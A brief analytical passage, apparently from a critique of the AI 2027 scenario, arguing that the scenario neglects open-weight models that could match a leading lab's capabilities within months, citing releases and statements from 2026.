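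Open-weight models nearly disappear from *AI 2027* after early 2026, when one of them matches OpenBrain's previous public model. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its best system, and the government believes terrorists who got its weights might be able to destroy civilisation. If open models stayed about four months behind, a company could publish the weights of an equally capable model before the end of the year, while OpenBrain and DeepCent were still racing each other. Anthropic noted in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models private, which would prevent such a release, but Moonshot published the weights of its strongest model in November.
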